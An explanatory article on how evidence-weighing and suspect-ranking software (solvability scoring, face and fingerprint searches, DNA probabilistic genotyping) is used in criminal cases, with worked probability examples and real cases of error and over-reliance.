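# Can software decide guilt? Evidence-weighing tools in criminal investigation and the risk of over-reliance

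## What do these programs do in a criminal case?

Police forces, forensic laboratories, prosecutors and courts use computer programs at many points in a criminal case. Some programs search databases of faces, fingerprints or DNA profiles for people who may have left a trace at a crime scene. Others calculate how strongly a trace points to a particular person. Newer programs use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn statements, reports and phone messages into summaries or suggestions about what to do next. Nearly all of these are decision-support systems, meaning they inform decisions that people still have to make. An officer makes the arrest, a prosecutor brings the charge, and a jury or magistrate convicts.

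Such tools are already common. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), a post for the campaign group Liberty, cites a university project's map of more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales. The project's interim report, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025), divides the justice system into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and finds that police rely heavily on private suppliers.

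### One burglary

Suppose someone breaks into a terraced house in an English town while the owner is away. The burglar smashes the kitchen window, takes a laptop and some jewellery, and leaves a smear of blood on the window frame and part of a fingermark on the sill. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a blurred picture of a man in the alley at ten past two.

Police can use software to help decide whether to investigate a case at all. In January 2018 Kent Police began using the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, or EBIT, which McFadzien (2020) and several co-authors from Kent Police and Cambridge describe. The published model covers minor assaults and public order offences, so burglary would need its own model, though the same method would apply. A member of staff answers eight questions about whether the victim supports a prosecution, whether there is a named suspect, a cooperative witness,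 CCTV, police testimony, forensic evidence and a link to other cases, and whether the report came within 28 days. A formula fitted to 1,004 past cases turns the answers into a solvability score between 0 and 1, which the user never sees. A score above 0.5 sends the case to an investigator. For lower scores, the software prompts further questions, such as whether the same suspect has harmed the victim before, and then recommends either closing the case until new evidence appears or passing it to a supervisor.

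When the developers tried the formula on 931 other past cases, it would have sent 31 per cent of them forward and dropped 26 that police had solved. Those 26 were 2.8 per cent of the sample but nearly one in five of its solved cases, which numbered about 139 going by the paper's other figures. In six months of live use, 3,427 of 7,947 cases went forward and police solved 175 of those, about 5 per cent, against 39 per cent in the test. The live figures don't show how many of the other 4,520 cases a detective would have solved, because little new evidence usually emerges once a case is closed. McFadzien's affiliations also include the company that, as the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* page advertises, has built such tools for four forces.

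Suppose the burglary case goes forward because there is a camera image and some blood, but nobody has a name yet. A ranking program can supply names. IDENT1, the United Kingdom's national fingerprint system, compares a mark from a scene with the prints on file and returns a candidate list of the people whose prints are most similar, which a human examiner then works through. A face search similarly compares the doorbell picture with photographs from past arrests. These searches rank people by likeness and use no information about the burglary itself. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, somebody comes top even if the burglar is not in the database.

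Suppose the mark on the sill is too poor to search, and the face search ranks a handyman called Cole second. Police have his photograph because they once arrested him after a pub fight and released him without charge, but they have no DNA profile for him. A detective thinks the likeness is good and learns that Cole lives six streets away and has done repairs on the road where the burglary happened.

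Once officers arrest Cole and take a mouth swab, software can do a second job, which is to compare the smear with one person and measure the strength of the evidence. The smear holds DNA from more than one person, and laboratories interpret such mixtures with probabilistic genotyping programs. STRmix is one of the two main ones in the United States, according to the book chapter *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024). Its output is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA findings are if Cole contributed to the smear than if he did not. Software of this kind does not propose Cole as a suspect, because it needs his DNA profile, or someone else's, as an input.

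The detective's file contains interview recordings, the neighbour's statement, a download of Cole's phone and the laboratory report. A third sort of program, such as the American product TRULEO, takes in all of this and produces an assessment of the whole case. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) quotes a testimonial that credits TRULEO with producing timelines, summaries and recommended next steps from a police department's case files.

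British forces want such help mainly because they have so much material to review. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* explains that current rules require officers to write a summary by hand of every file that could be relevant, and that the average fraud case contains more than four million documents. The same duty applies in cases with far fewer documents, such as burglaries. PoliceAI, the government's new centre for AI in policing, will run pilots in up to ten forces during 2026-27 to help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence, according to *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*.

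The police pass a summary on to whoever decides on the charge. *LLM Evaluation PROBabLE Futures Policy Brief* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists support for charging decisions among the possible police uses of language models. In August, Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported that a Derbyshire detective faces a criminal investigation over allegations that a chatbot produced case paperwork meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, and forces in England and Wales have had to pause some uses of generative AI, including the preparation of court statements.

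If Cole's case reaches trial, software will play an indirect part there too. A forensic scientist will testify about the blood and give a number that a program computed.

### The thresholds along the way

The legal test gets stricter with each step in Cole's case. A lead doesn't have to meet any test, so detectives may follow up the second-ranked person on a candidate list just as they may follow up an anonymous phone call.

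Arrest does have a legal test. In England and Wales the arresting officer must actually suspect the person, have reasonable grounds for the suspicion, and reasonably believe that the arrest is necessary, for example to allow a prompt investigation. American law requires probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the suspect committed the crime. Lawyers usually consider probable cause somewhat more demanding, though the US Supreme Court has declined to put a percentage on it. Both standards are far lower than the one for conviction at trial, so a program's output can be weak evidence and still matter a great deal to an arrest. In the burglary, police made the arrest because of a likeness in a blurred picture, a nearby address and some knowledge of the street, and the arrest then made the DNA comparison possible. In real cases, police have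 arrested the wrong person on less evidence.

In England and Wales, the police decide whether to charge in less serious cases, and the Crown Prosecution Service decides in the others. Under the Service's test, as Taka and colleagues summarise it, there must be enough admissible, reliable evidence to give a "realistic prospect of conviction", and a prosecution must also serve the public interest. Prosecutors take "realistic prospect" to mean that a court is more likely than not to convict. In the United States, the law requires only probable cause to bring a charge, although many prosecutors' offices apply a stricter standard.

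A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges now usually tell jurors that they must be sure. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* treats this standard as one of several safeguards against error, and one that applies late in a case. It argues that American courts rely almost entirely on measures taken at trial or after the evidence is in, and do little to make sure that evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. A guilty plea removes even the late safeguard. If Cole's solicitor sees a huge number in the laboratory report and advises him to plead guilty for a shorter sentence, and he does, no jury will weigh that number. The British government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) counts more early guilty pleas among the benefits of AI that handles case information, but they are a benefit only when the defendant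 is guilty.

### Whose blood, who climbed in, and was it burglary

In his interview, Cole says that he repaired that window frame two weeks before the break-in and cut his hand doing it. His earlier work in the street, which helped to justify his arrest, now supports his defence. The DNA result does little to counter his account, however large the number, because he agrees that the blood is his.

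Forensic scientists deal with this by sorting the questions in a case into levels. For each level they write down a pair of propositions, the competing statements between which they weigh the evidence. For the burglary the pairs would run roughly like this:

| Level | Prosecution's proposition | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-source | DNA in the smear came from Cole | The DNA came from other people |
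| Source | The blood came from Cole | The blood came from someone else |
| Activity | Cole broke the window and climbed in | Someone else broke in |
| Offence | Cole committed burglary | Cole did not commit burglary |

A genotyping program works on the top row. Inferring whose blood it is takes a small further step, since DNA can also come from skin cells. Inferring that this person broke in takes a much larger one, and it depends on facts that the software has no access to, such as whether the smear was under or over fresh paint, and whether there was blood on the broken edges of the glass, where a cut from a fortnight earlier could hardly have left any. Even after a question at the activity level is answered, the law still has to be applied. Burglary in England means entering a building as a trespasser and stealing, or intending to steal or to do certain other harm. If the owner had lost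 her keys and asked Cole to get in through the window, he would have done the act but committed no crime. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Activity level propositions* makes the same point using the example of a kick, which may be lawful depending on the context.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, a guide for lawyers and expert witnesses, works through a harder example. Two masked men rob a couple at home, and one ties the woman's wrists with tights she had worn to a crowded pub the evening before. The suspect says he was in that pub and brushed against the legs of a woman in tights several times as he passed her on the stairs. If this may be true, a match between his DNA and DNA on the tights does not by itself show which account is right. The scientist would have to look at how much DNA there was and where, since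 someone who gripped the fabric hard for minutes should leave a different pattern from someone who touched it in passing. But to save money, the police in the example had sent the laboratory only one piece cut from the tights. The guide warns that reports about the source of DNA are cheaper to produce than reports about the activity that left it there, and that courts can easily overestimate the value of source reports.

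Moving up a level doesn't always help the defendant. In another of the guide's examples, a man accused of stamping on someone's head has the victim's blood on his shoes, and the pattern of the staining adds a good deal of weight against him beyond that of the DNA match alone. Whether the move helps or hurts the defendant, a figure is meaningful only for the pair of propositions behind it. *Interpreting small quantities of DNA*, one of the early papers on these levels, pointed out that the inference about where DNA came from might be overwhelmingly strong while the jury has to consider a different question.

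### Who made the decision?

People made every decision about Cole, but that doesn't show how much the programs influenced those decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a program's output too readily, even against other evidence. Over-reliance here means following the output when it is wrong and the person could have noticed.

If Cole is innocent and the detective had a hotel receipt on her desk placing him in another county that night, arresting him because of the face search would be over-reliance. If there was no receipt, and Cole really did look like the man in the alley, the arrest would be a mistake but not over-reliance, because nothing available to her showed the error. Measuring over-reliance therefore requires knowing when the tool was wrong and what else the officer had to go on, not just how often officers agree with it. In briefing sheets for a workshop on police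 AI, Jorgensen and colleagues warn that officers may think a tool is more objective than they are. They also mention research in which practitioners followed AI advice more when it agreed with what they already thought, a pattern called selective adherence.

Official policy leaves decisions to people. According to the government's factsheet, chief officers decide when and how their forces use AI, and PoliceAI will take no operational decisions on what the models produce. This makes clear who is responsible, but it can be wrong as a description of what happened in a given case, for a reason that has little to do with psychology. A program often determines what the person gets to decide about. The detective chose among the faces on the list, which could not include a burglar whom police had never photographed. A prosecutor who reads a summary cannot weigh a witness statement that the summary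 leaves out. With EBIT, the person who closes a case has answered the questions but does not know whether the score was 0.49 or 0.01.

By a better test, the program made the decision, regardless of who signed the form, if changing only its output would have reversed the decision and the person lacked the information, time or authority to reject that output. In the workshop, 30 police officers, community representatives and academics rated 13 uses of AI. Without prompting, they raised a similar question, whether a tool helps an officer judge or in effect decides for the officer. They were more willing to accept tools that added a layer of information. Five groups rated AI advice on whether to continue an investigation, with EBIT as the example, and three of them called the risk unacceptable. Most participants came through a police programme on racial disparities, so their ratings can't be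 taken as public opinion, but half of them were police.

The College of Policing now teaches officers who use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to follow the rule "Use. Check. Own." Checking takes time, and one workshop group discussing AI transcripts of interviews asked how much time anybody saves "if everything is being checked over".

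## How does a program measure the weight of one trace against one suspect?

A forensic scientist would give a jury a likelihood ratio for the smear on the window frame. The program calculates this ratio by dividing the probability of the findings if Cole contributed to the smear by their probability if he did not. A ratio above 1 supports the proposition that he contributed, a ratio below 1 supports the alternative, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

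To get from this ratio to the probability that the DNA is Cole's, a court needs a second number, the prior odds, meaning the odds that it was his before anybody tested the smear. The rule that joins the two comes from Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds once the findings are in.

### Ten thousand other people

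Cole's smear is a mixture, so a spot of blood from one person makes a simpler first example. Suppose that before the test, 10,000 other people were each as likely as the suspect to have left it, so the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. For a clean stain like this, a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 means that about one unrelated person in a million shares the profile. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 100 to 1, or a probability of about 99 per cent that the suspect is the source. If the DNA had partly decayed and the ratio were only 10,000, the posterior odds would be 1 to 1, or a probability of 50 per cent.

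Counting people shows why the second answer is correct. If one person in 10,000 has the profile, about one of the 10,000 others will have it by chance. That leaves two candidates, and the DNA does not distinguish between them.

A prosecutor who told the jury that there was only a one in 10,000 chance that somebody else left the blood would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy. The one in 10,000 is the probability of the findings if the suspect is not the source. The jury needs the probability that he is not the source, given the findings, which here is one in two. Even with the ratio of a million, it is about one in 100, not one in a million. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) point out in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the difference in wording is slight. An analyst may say that the results are a million times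 more likely if the DNA came from this man than if it came from someone else, but not that the DNA is a million times more likely to have come from him.

The best-known English example is the trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998. Xu and Vinci (2023), in *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It*, describe how the paediatrician Roy Meadow took 1 in 8,543 as the chance of one cot death, squared it, and told the jury that the chance of two was about 1 in 73 million. He shouldn't have squared it, because two deaths in one family may share a genetic or environmental cause. The jury could also easily mistake the result for the chance that she was innocent. They needed to compare it with the chance of a mother killing two babies, which is also tiny. Clark spent three years in prison before her second appeal succeeded.

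This calculation assumes that the laboratory makes no mistakes. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would report a match to the suspect even though the blood isn't his, because someone swapped two tubes or his DNA got onto the swab from another exhibit. A suspect who didn't leave the blood would then have a one-in-a-million chance of matching by coincidence and a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching through error. These add up to 0.001001, so the ratio falls from 1,000,000 to about 1,000. The posterior odds fall to about 1 to 10, and the probability that he is the source falls to about 9 per cent.

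Even with a profile so rare that its coincidence rate is one in a billion, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would limit the ratio to about 1,000. The software can't remove this limit because its calculation assumes that the profiles came from the labelled items. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only illustrative, and the relevant errors are those that would produce a false match to this particular suspect. Testing a second sample separately reduces the risk from swapped tubes, but not the risk that somebody contaminated the scene.

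The scientist doesn't know the prior odds, which depend on everything else in the case, such as Cole's address and the doorbell picture, so scientists usually report the ratio and leave the prior to the court. Some American critics object that a ratio still appears to answer the jury's own question and so undermines the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial* (2025), replies that these critics misunderstand what an expert's opinion is for. The arithmetic supports Sallavaci here, because a ratio doesn't commit anyone to a starting view about the defendant. But that is easy to forget when the ratio is put into words. The scale that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018 calls ratios from 10,000 up to a million "strong support", yet in the example a ratio of 10,000 left the probability at 50 per cent. Experiments can test whether jurors interpret such phrases correctly.

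### Inside a genotyping program

For a stain from one person, the calculation depends mostly on how common the DNA profile is. Mixtures of DNA from several people are harder. *First impressions matter*, a study of attempts to bring probabilities into fingerprint work, describes how more sensitive DNA tests made mixtures common. Analysts developed statistical workarounds, but these could be biased if the analyst chose one reading of the mixture before calculating its rarity. Probabilistic genotyping includes the other possible readings in the calculation.

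The laboratory first copies about 20 short stretches of DNA. Each contains a small sequence that repeats a different number of times in different people, so the length of the stretch varies. Everyone has two versions of each stretch, one from each parent. A machine plots the versions as peaks on a chart. The position of a peak shows the number of repeats, and its height roughly shows how much DNA there was. One person normally produces at most two peaks per stretch, so four peaks mean at least two people.

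When a sample contains very little DNA, the chart is less reliable. A version that was in the sample may produce no peak, or a stray peak may appear. The copying also creates "stutter", a small false peak that usually sits one repeat below a real one.

The analyst then picks the propositions and a population database. With most programs, she also sets a threshold and discards peaks below it. She must also estimate how many people contributed DNA, because the true number is unknown in real casework. *Variation in Assessments of Suitability and Number of Contributors for DNA Mixtures* (2023) found that most wrong estimates were too high, and earlier research suggests that overestimates distort the ratio less than underestimates do. Even so, in *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems*, a study of real casework samples, changing the assumed number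 by one pushed one ratio below 1, so that it favoured the other proposition.

Suppose two people contributed to the smear, and at one stretch the chart has tall peaks at 12 and 16 repeats and short ones at 9 and 15. The tall peaks probably belong to whoever left more DNA. The other person might have 9 and 15. Or the peak at 15 might be stutter from the tall 16, and the other person might have 9 and 16, with the 16 hidden under the tall peak.

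STRmix weighs the possible combinations of versions by simulation. It starts with a guess at each person's pair of versions, how much DNA each person left and how far it had decayed, and calculates how well the guess accounts for the heights on the chart. It then changes part of the guess at random, tending to keep changes that improve the fit, and repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. The share of time it spends on each combination becomes that combination's weight. Statisticians call this method Markov chain Monte Carlo. Because it involves chance, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers.

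The program uses Cole's own profile only at this step. Suppose his pair at this stretch is 9,15, which 2% of people have. If all the weight is on 9,15, the ratio for this stretch is 1 / 0.02, or 50. Now suppose half the weight is on 9,15 and half is on 9,16, which 8% of people have. The top of the ratio is the weight on Cole's pair, 0.5. The bottom is the average weight for a person picked at random, which is 0.5 × 0.02 plus 0.5 × 0.08, or 0.05. The ratio drops to 10.

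The program repeats this for every stretch and multiplies the results, which is why the totals get so large. Twenty stretches with a ratio of 10 each give a total of 1 followed by 20 zeros.

The alternative proposition can affect the ratio as much as the chart does. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example that uses two stretches of DNA from a mixture. The ratio was 4,143 when the analyst assumed that the victim's DNA was present, 2,895 without that assumption, and 1,144 after a correction for shared ancestry. It was 8 when the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother instead of a stranger.

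### Similarity scores and calibration

Fingerprints and voices have no equivalent of the population tables that make DNA calculations possible. A program that compares two fingermarks or two recordings gives a similarity score. To convert this score into a likelihood ratio, researchers run the program on many pairs known to share a source and many known not to, and measure how often each score occurs in the two groups. If scores in a certain band occur in 8 per cent of the pairs that share a source and 0.02 per cent of those that don't, the likelihood ratio for that band is 400.

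The pairs have to resemble the case, because scores for clean prints from a police station are no guide to a smudged partial mark on a window sill, and scores for studio recordings are no guide to a threatening call from a moving car. A score may also leave out how rare the shared features are, so pairs that share common features can get the same ratio as pairs that share rare ones.

Calibration measures whether a program's likelihood ratios overstate or understate the strength of the evidence. In a well-calibrated system, a ratio of 1,000 occurs about 1,000 times as often when the suspect is the source as when he isn't. A program could give every true source a higher ratio than every stranger and still be badly calibrated, if it routinely reported a million where the results justified a thousand.

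Calibration is also hard to check for very large ratios. In a 2024 paper quoted by Butler and colleagues, Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, and others note that checking a ratio of a billion takes more than a billion comparisons with people who did not contribute to the trace, unless researchers use a sampling shortcut. The largest numbers that juries hear therefore depend mainly on the model being right, because simple counting can check only the smaller ones.

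### What the tests found

Laboratories validate a genotyping program by running it on mixtures they have made themselves, so they know whose DNA is in them. STRmix has been tested extensively in this way. A 2026 review, *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, cites a study in which 31 laboratories examined 2,825 mixtures and reported consistent performance across kits, instruments and mixing proportions.

In one of the more informative tests, NIST scientists Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021, *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*) gave STRmix and the free program EuroForMix the same 428 DNA mixtures from two, three or four people. They compared each mixture with its real contributors and with an equal number of people who had not contributed to it, and published all the ratios.

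| Result | STRmix | EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|
| Real contributors with a ratio below 1 | 26 of 1,257 | 6 of 1,257 |
| Non-contributors with a ratio above 1 | 17 of 1,257 | 209 of 1,257 |
| Highest ratio for a non-contributor | 587 | 167 |

Statistically, the two programs were equally good at telling contributors from non-contributors. Both sometimes wrongly supported the inclusion of a non-contributor, but only weakly. With the prior odds of 1 to 10,000 used earlier, even a likelihood ratio of 587 gives a probability below 6 per cent that the suspect contributed. The test can't rule out rarer and larger errors. Because its non-contributors were drawn at random from a population dataset, it is also a poor guide to cases where the real culprit is the suspect's brother.

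In two more alarming failures, STRmix gave ratios of zero, a complete exclusion, to people who had contributed DNA, because a single stretch came out as impossible. When Riman and colleagues ran the simulation for longer, both ratios rose above 10 to the power 19. An analyst who checked the results for each stretch would probably have spotted the problem, since nearly all the others supported inclusion.

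Much of the variation in practice comes from what laboratories feed into the software. When three laboratories, including the FBI's, ran STRmix on identical files with the same number of contributors, more than 92 per cent of their ratios agreed within a factor of ten. In a proficiency test, by contrast, laboratories made their own choices about a four-person mixture with some DNA missing. The participants, who used several programs and different propositions, estimated between three and five contributors and gave ratios from 100 to 10 to the power 28. Seven results wrongly favoured exclusion.

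NIST published its review of the field in draft in 2021 and in final form in December 2024, after 63 sets of public comments. Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best tool available for assessing whose DNA is in a mixture, provided that the laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as the one in the case. But they decline to say how reliable the programs are overall, partly because a sample has no single true likelihood ratio to check an answer against. They also found that the public validation data lack the detail outsiders need to judge reliability. Several laboratories offered to show the NIST team their data privately, but the team refused because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

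The case for these programs is strong when a person left a fair amount of DNA in a mixture from a few people. When the person left very little, the case depends on tests that the laboratory may never have published.

### When STRmix and TrueAllele disagree

In a federal case in California, a man accused of drug possession asked for DNA tests on two packages. For one of them, STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the proposition that he had not contributed DNA. TrueAllele, made by Cybergenetics, gave a ratio between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of the same proposition, depending on the reference population. On the scale above, the STRmix result is limited support and the TrueAllele result is very strong support.

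Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared the two results one stretch of DNA at a time. He traced the gap to differences in the models, the thresholds and the estimated share of DNA from each person, and to an ad hoc rule that TrueAllele applied at some stretches. He concluded that such results depend on a "lattice of contestable assumptions" and that laboratories should test the programs on samples very like those in the case.

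The makers of both programs replied. In a commentary on Thompson's paper, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) attributed the gap to the data: TrueAllele had used 210 peaks, while STRmix, with its threshold, had used 24. When they lowered the threshold so that STRmix had 54 peaks, its ratio rose to 4.8 million in the man's favour, close to TrueAllele's. They also said that the supposedly ad hoc rule came from a validation study, and that Thompson had cited only three of eight peer-reviewed validation studies of TrueAllele. Perlin, who is from Cybergenetics, is listed as an author of seven of those eight in their references.

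In a commentary on the same paper, Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024), who include developers of STRmix, agreed that more similar inputs bring the outputs closer together. But they warned against trying out different thresholds in casework. They said laboratories should base the threshold on whether the extra peaks are reliable data, not on how those peaks change the ratio.

Both replies explain the gap, but it could still do harm. In Cybergenetics' runs, STRmix's support for the man's exclusion went from 3.35 to 30.5 million when only the threshold changed. A laboratory has to fix that threshold beforehand, and a court that hears one number cannot tell how far another reasonable choice would have moved it. In this case both programs favoured the defendant, the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, and there was no trial.

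Different programs have also given different results for the same DNA evidence. In New York in 2016, Nick Hillary stood trial for the murder of a 12-year-old boy. TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from under the boy's fingernails did not support the prosecution's case, but STRmix's analysis implicated Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that ran the test had not done its own validation, and later acquitted him.

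In a 2024 comparison summarised by Butler and colleagues, Greenspoon and others ran both programs on 48 made-up mixtures. In 79 of 152 pairs, the two ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other, and in 40 they differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Greenspoon's team judged that only 14 of the differences would affect the conclusion about a person. In the most extreme case, TrueAllele's ratio was below one in ten million and STRmix's was above a million. That mixture had four contributors, one of whom had left a small amount of degraded DNA. The results differed because the programs handle missing peaks and stutter differently, much as in the example of the peak at 15.

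Disagreement matters less at the top of the scale, because the chance of a laboratory error caps the weight of the evidence far below a ratio of either 10 to the power 20 or 10 to the power 24. A shift from 1,000 to 10, or from 10 to a tenth, can change a verdict, and traces from minor contributors often fall in that range. Some differences may also come from coding errors. One comparison with STRmix uncovered such an error in how EuroForMix handled stutter. Whether a defendant can examine the code for these errors is both a legal and a scientific question.

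### How and when the DNA arrived

The smear is equally likely to match Cole's DNA profile whether he cut himself breaking in or mending the frame, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 on that question, whatever figure the laboratory reported.

Butler and colleagues note that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce very similar ratios, though they may mean very different things in a case. People also pick up one another's DNA, for instance by shaking hands, and can leave it on things the other person never touched. Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach (2023) report in *'Is your accuser me, or is it the software?'* that the DNA analysts they studied at a large American laboratory do not testify about how or why DNA got where it was found.

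A scientist can still calculate a ratio comparing Cole's account with the prosecution's, but it takes different numbers. Experiments have to show how often someone who climbs through a broken window leaves that much blood on that part of the frame, and how likely it is that blood from a cut two weeks earlier would still be there. *Assessment of DNA Transfer on Drug Packages*, which simulated DNA transfer in cars and homes, reports that courts increasingly ask for such assessments. Butler and colleagues found there was still too little data from realistic conditions. If the California tests had put the defendant's DNA on the package, the court would still have had to decide whether he had handled the package or his DNA had come from something else it touched.

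## How does a program rank possible suspects, and what does first place mean?

A likelihood ratio weighs a trace against one suspect, so somebody has to name the suspect first. Often the name comes from a witness or a detective's enquiries. When police have a trace but no name, they can search a database. Cole came into the burglary case this way, after a face search ranked him second.

### From the trace to the list

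A fingerprint search relies on the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Software can usually find these in a clean print, but an examiner may have to mark them by hand in a smudged print from a crime scene. The program then compares the pattern of points with that of every finger in the database and gives each comparison a similarity score, which rises as more points line up.

A face search uses a neural network, a program trained on a very large number of photographs, to turn each face into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until pictures of the same person give more similar numbers than pictures of different people. Police run every photograph in the gallery through the network in advance. When a new probe arrives, the program converts it and measures how close its numbers are to those of each gallery entry. No single number corresponds to a feature an officer could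 point to, such as a scar or the shape of an ear.

The program then sorts the entries by score and shows the operator the highest-scoring ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes two settings that control how many she sees. One is the length of the list, which was 200 in the laboratory's test. The other is a threshold, the minimum score an entry needs to appear. NIST (2021) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification".

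A poor probe image can make the ranking unreliable. In the laboratory's test, staff marked the eyes by hand and re-ran 28 searches that had given odd results, some because the program had picked up a small face in the background. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that police users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

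Without a threshold, the program always ranks someone first, even when the culprit isn't in the gallery. In fingerprint work, the list often contains only innocent people. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) created candidate lists to test how list order sways examiners. They left the true match off most of the lists because most searches in real casework find no match.

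Even a very accurate program will put an innocent person first in most searches if most culprits are not in the gallery. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where their photograph was in the gallery. If only 40 per cent of culprits are in a police gallery, a program that good will still put an innocent person first in about 60 per cent of searches. Cole's second place means only that the program rated one other photograph in the gallery as more like the man in the alley than his.

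### One hit in four

A threshold removes most of the strangers. Suppose the gallery holds a million people, and police set the threshold so that only one in a million comparisons between different people passes it. Suppose also that there is a 40 per cent chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and a 90 per cent chance that the search finds him if he is.

Each search produces an average of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, true hits. It also makes about a million comparisons with innocent people, which produce one false hit on average at a false-hit rate of one in a million. A hundred searches would give about 36 true hits and 100 false ones, so about one hit in four is right.

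The rule from the last section gives the same answer. A hit has a likelihood ratio of 900,000, which is 0.9 divided by one in a million. But the 40 per cent chance is spread over a million people, so the prior odds for any one of them are about 4 in 10 million. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.36 to 1, or a probability of 26 per cent.

A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more people who look like him. The table uses the same rates and an invented but plausible chance that the culprit is in each gallery.

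| People in the gallery | Chance the culprit is among them | True hits per search | False hits per search | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15% | 0.135 | 0.1 | 57% |
| 1 million | 40% | 0.36 | 1 | 26% |
| 10 million | 60% | 0.54 | 10 | 5% |

Police find the most culprits by searching the largest gallery. But each search can return at most one true hit (leaving aside several photographs of the same man), while the number of false hits grows with the gallery. Police can raise the threshold to reduce false hits, but then they miss more culprits. They can also search only part of the gallery, such as men arrested in the region, which helps if the burglar is local.

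### The fourth name on the list

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near a station on the trains' route, and sent images of fingermarks from the bag to other countries. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs what the FBI did with one of them.

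An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked the features by hand and searched databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. The program returned up to 20 scored candidates from each database. Green decided that the fourth candidate from the criminal file had left the mark and, as was normal in his laboratory, stopped comparing the others on the list. He looked up the name only after that. It was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager, in 1985, for a car burglary. The charge had been dropped.

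An examiner with 35 years' experience confirmed the match. The upper left part of the mark didn't fit Mayfield's finger. A unit chief later said this gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally, noticed differences, and handed them back without finishing the comparison. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the mark to an Algerian man (Ryan, 2006, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*).

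Green didn't defer to the ranking, since three people had higher scores than Mayfield. The size of the search was a bigger problem. Dror and Wertheim note that the two prints were remarkably similar, and that only a system able to search tens of millions of prints could have paired them. If one person in ten million has a print that similar to the mark, an examiner who compares only suspects named by detectives will almost never come across one, while a search of 47 million people will turn up four or five. They argue that examiners should demand more similarity after a large search than they used to.

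The list doesn't excuse the examiners, though. The inspector general found that they overlooked "important differences" between the prints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work* (2006). A more careful comparison could have cleared Mayfield even though the program had put him on its list.

Agents learned only after the match that he was a Muslim, that he had attended a mosque also used by members of a local group accused of plotting to fight for the Taliban, and that he had once represented one of them in a child custody dispute. This information therefore can't have caused Green's original mistake. It was also poor corroboration, because police who investigate a stranger closely enough will often find something that looks suspicious. None of it connected him with Madrid, and the agents found no evidence of recent travel abroad.

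### Does a search weaken the match?

For about two decades, statisticians and lawyers disagreed over how a database search affects the strength of a match. Most of the argument was about DNA, but it applies to other traces too.

One side pointed out that every comparison adds another chance of a coincidental match. If one person in a million has the profile and police search 10,000 innocent people, the chance that at least one matches is about one in 100. On this view, the court should use the one-in-100 figure, which makes the match far weaker evidence than if police had tested a single suspect.

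The other side answered that the search had also ruled out everyone else in the database, so it tends to strengthen the case against the one person who matches. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (2012) calls this the prevailing and best-supported view.

Finding a suspect through a database search can strengthen the evidence against him if nobody else in the database matches. In the bloodstain example from the last section, 10,000 other people might have left the stain and one person in 10,000 had the profile, so a match left a 50 per cent probability that the suspect was the source. If police found him by searching a database that contained him and 4,000 of the others, and nobody else matched, only 6,000 other possible sources remain untested. On average 0.6 of them will have the profile by chance, so the probability rises to 1 / 1.6, or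 about 63 per cent. If everyone had been in the database and only he matched, he would have to be the source, yet the view that searching more people weakens a match implies that this search would weaken it the most.

Likewise, in the face example, an average hit is right 26 per cent of the time, but a search's only hit is right 36 per cent of the time, because the program has found no other match in the gallery.

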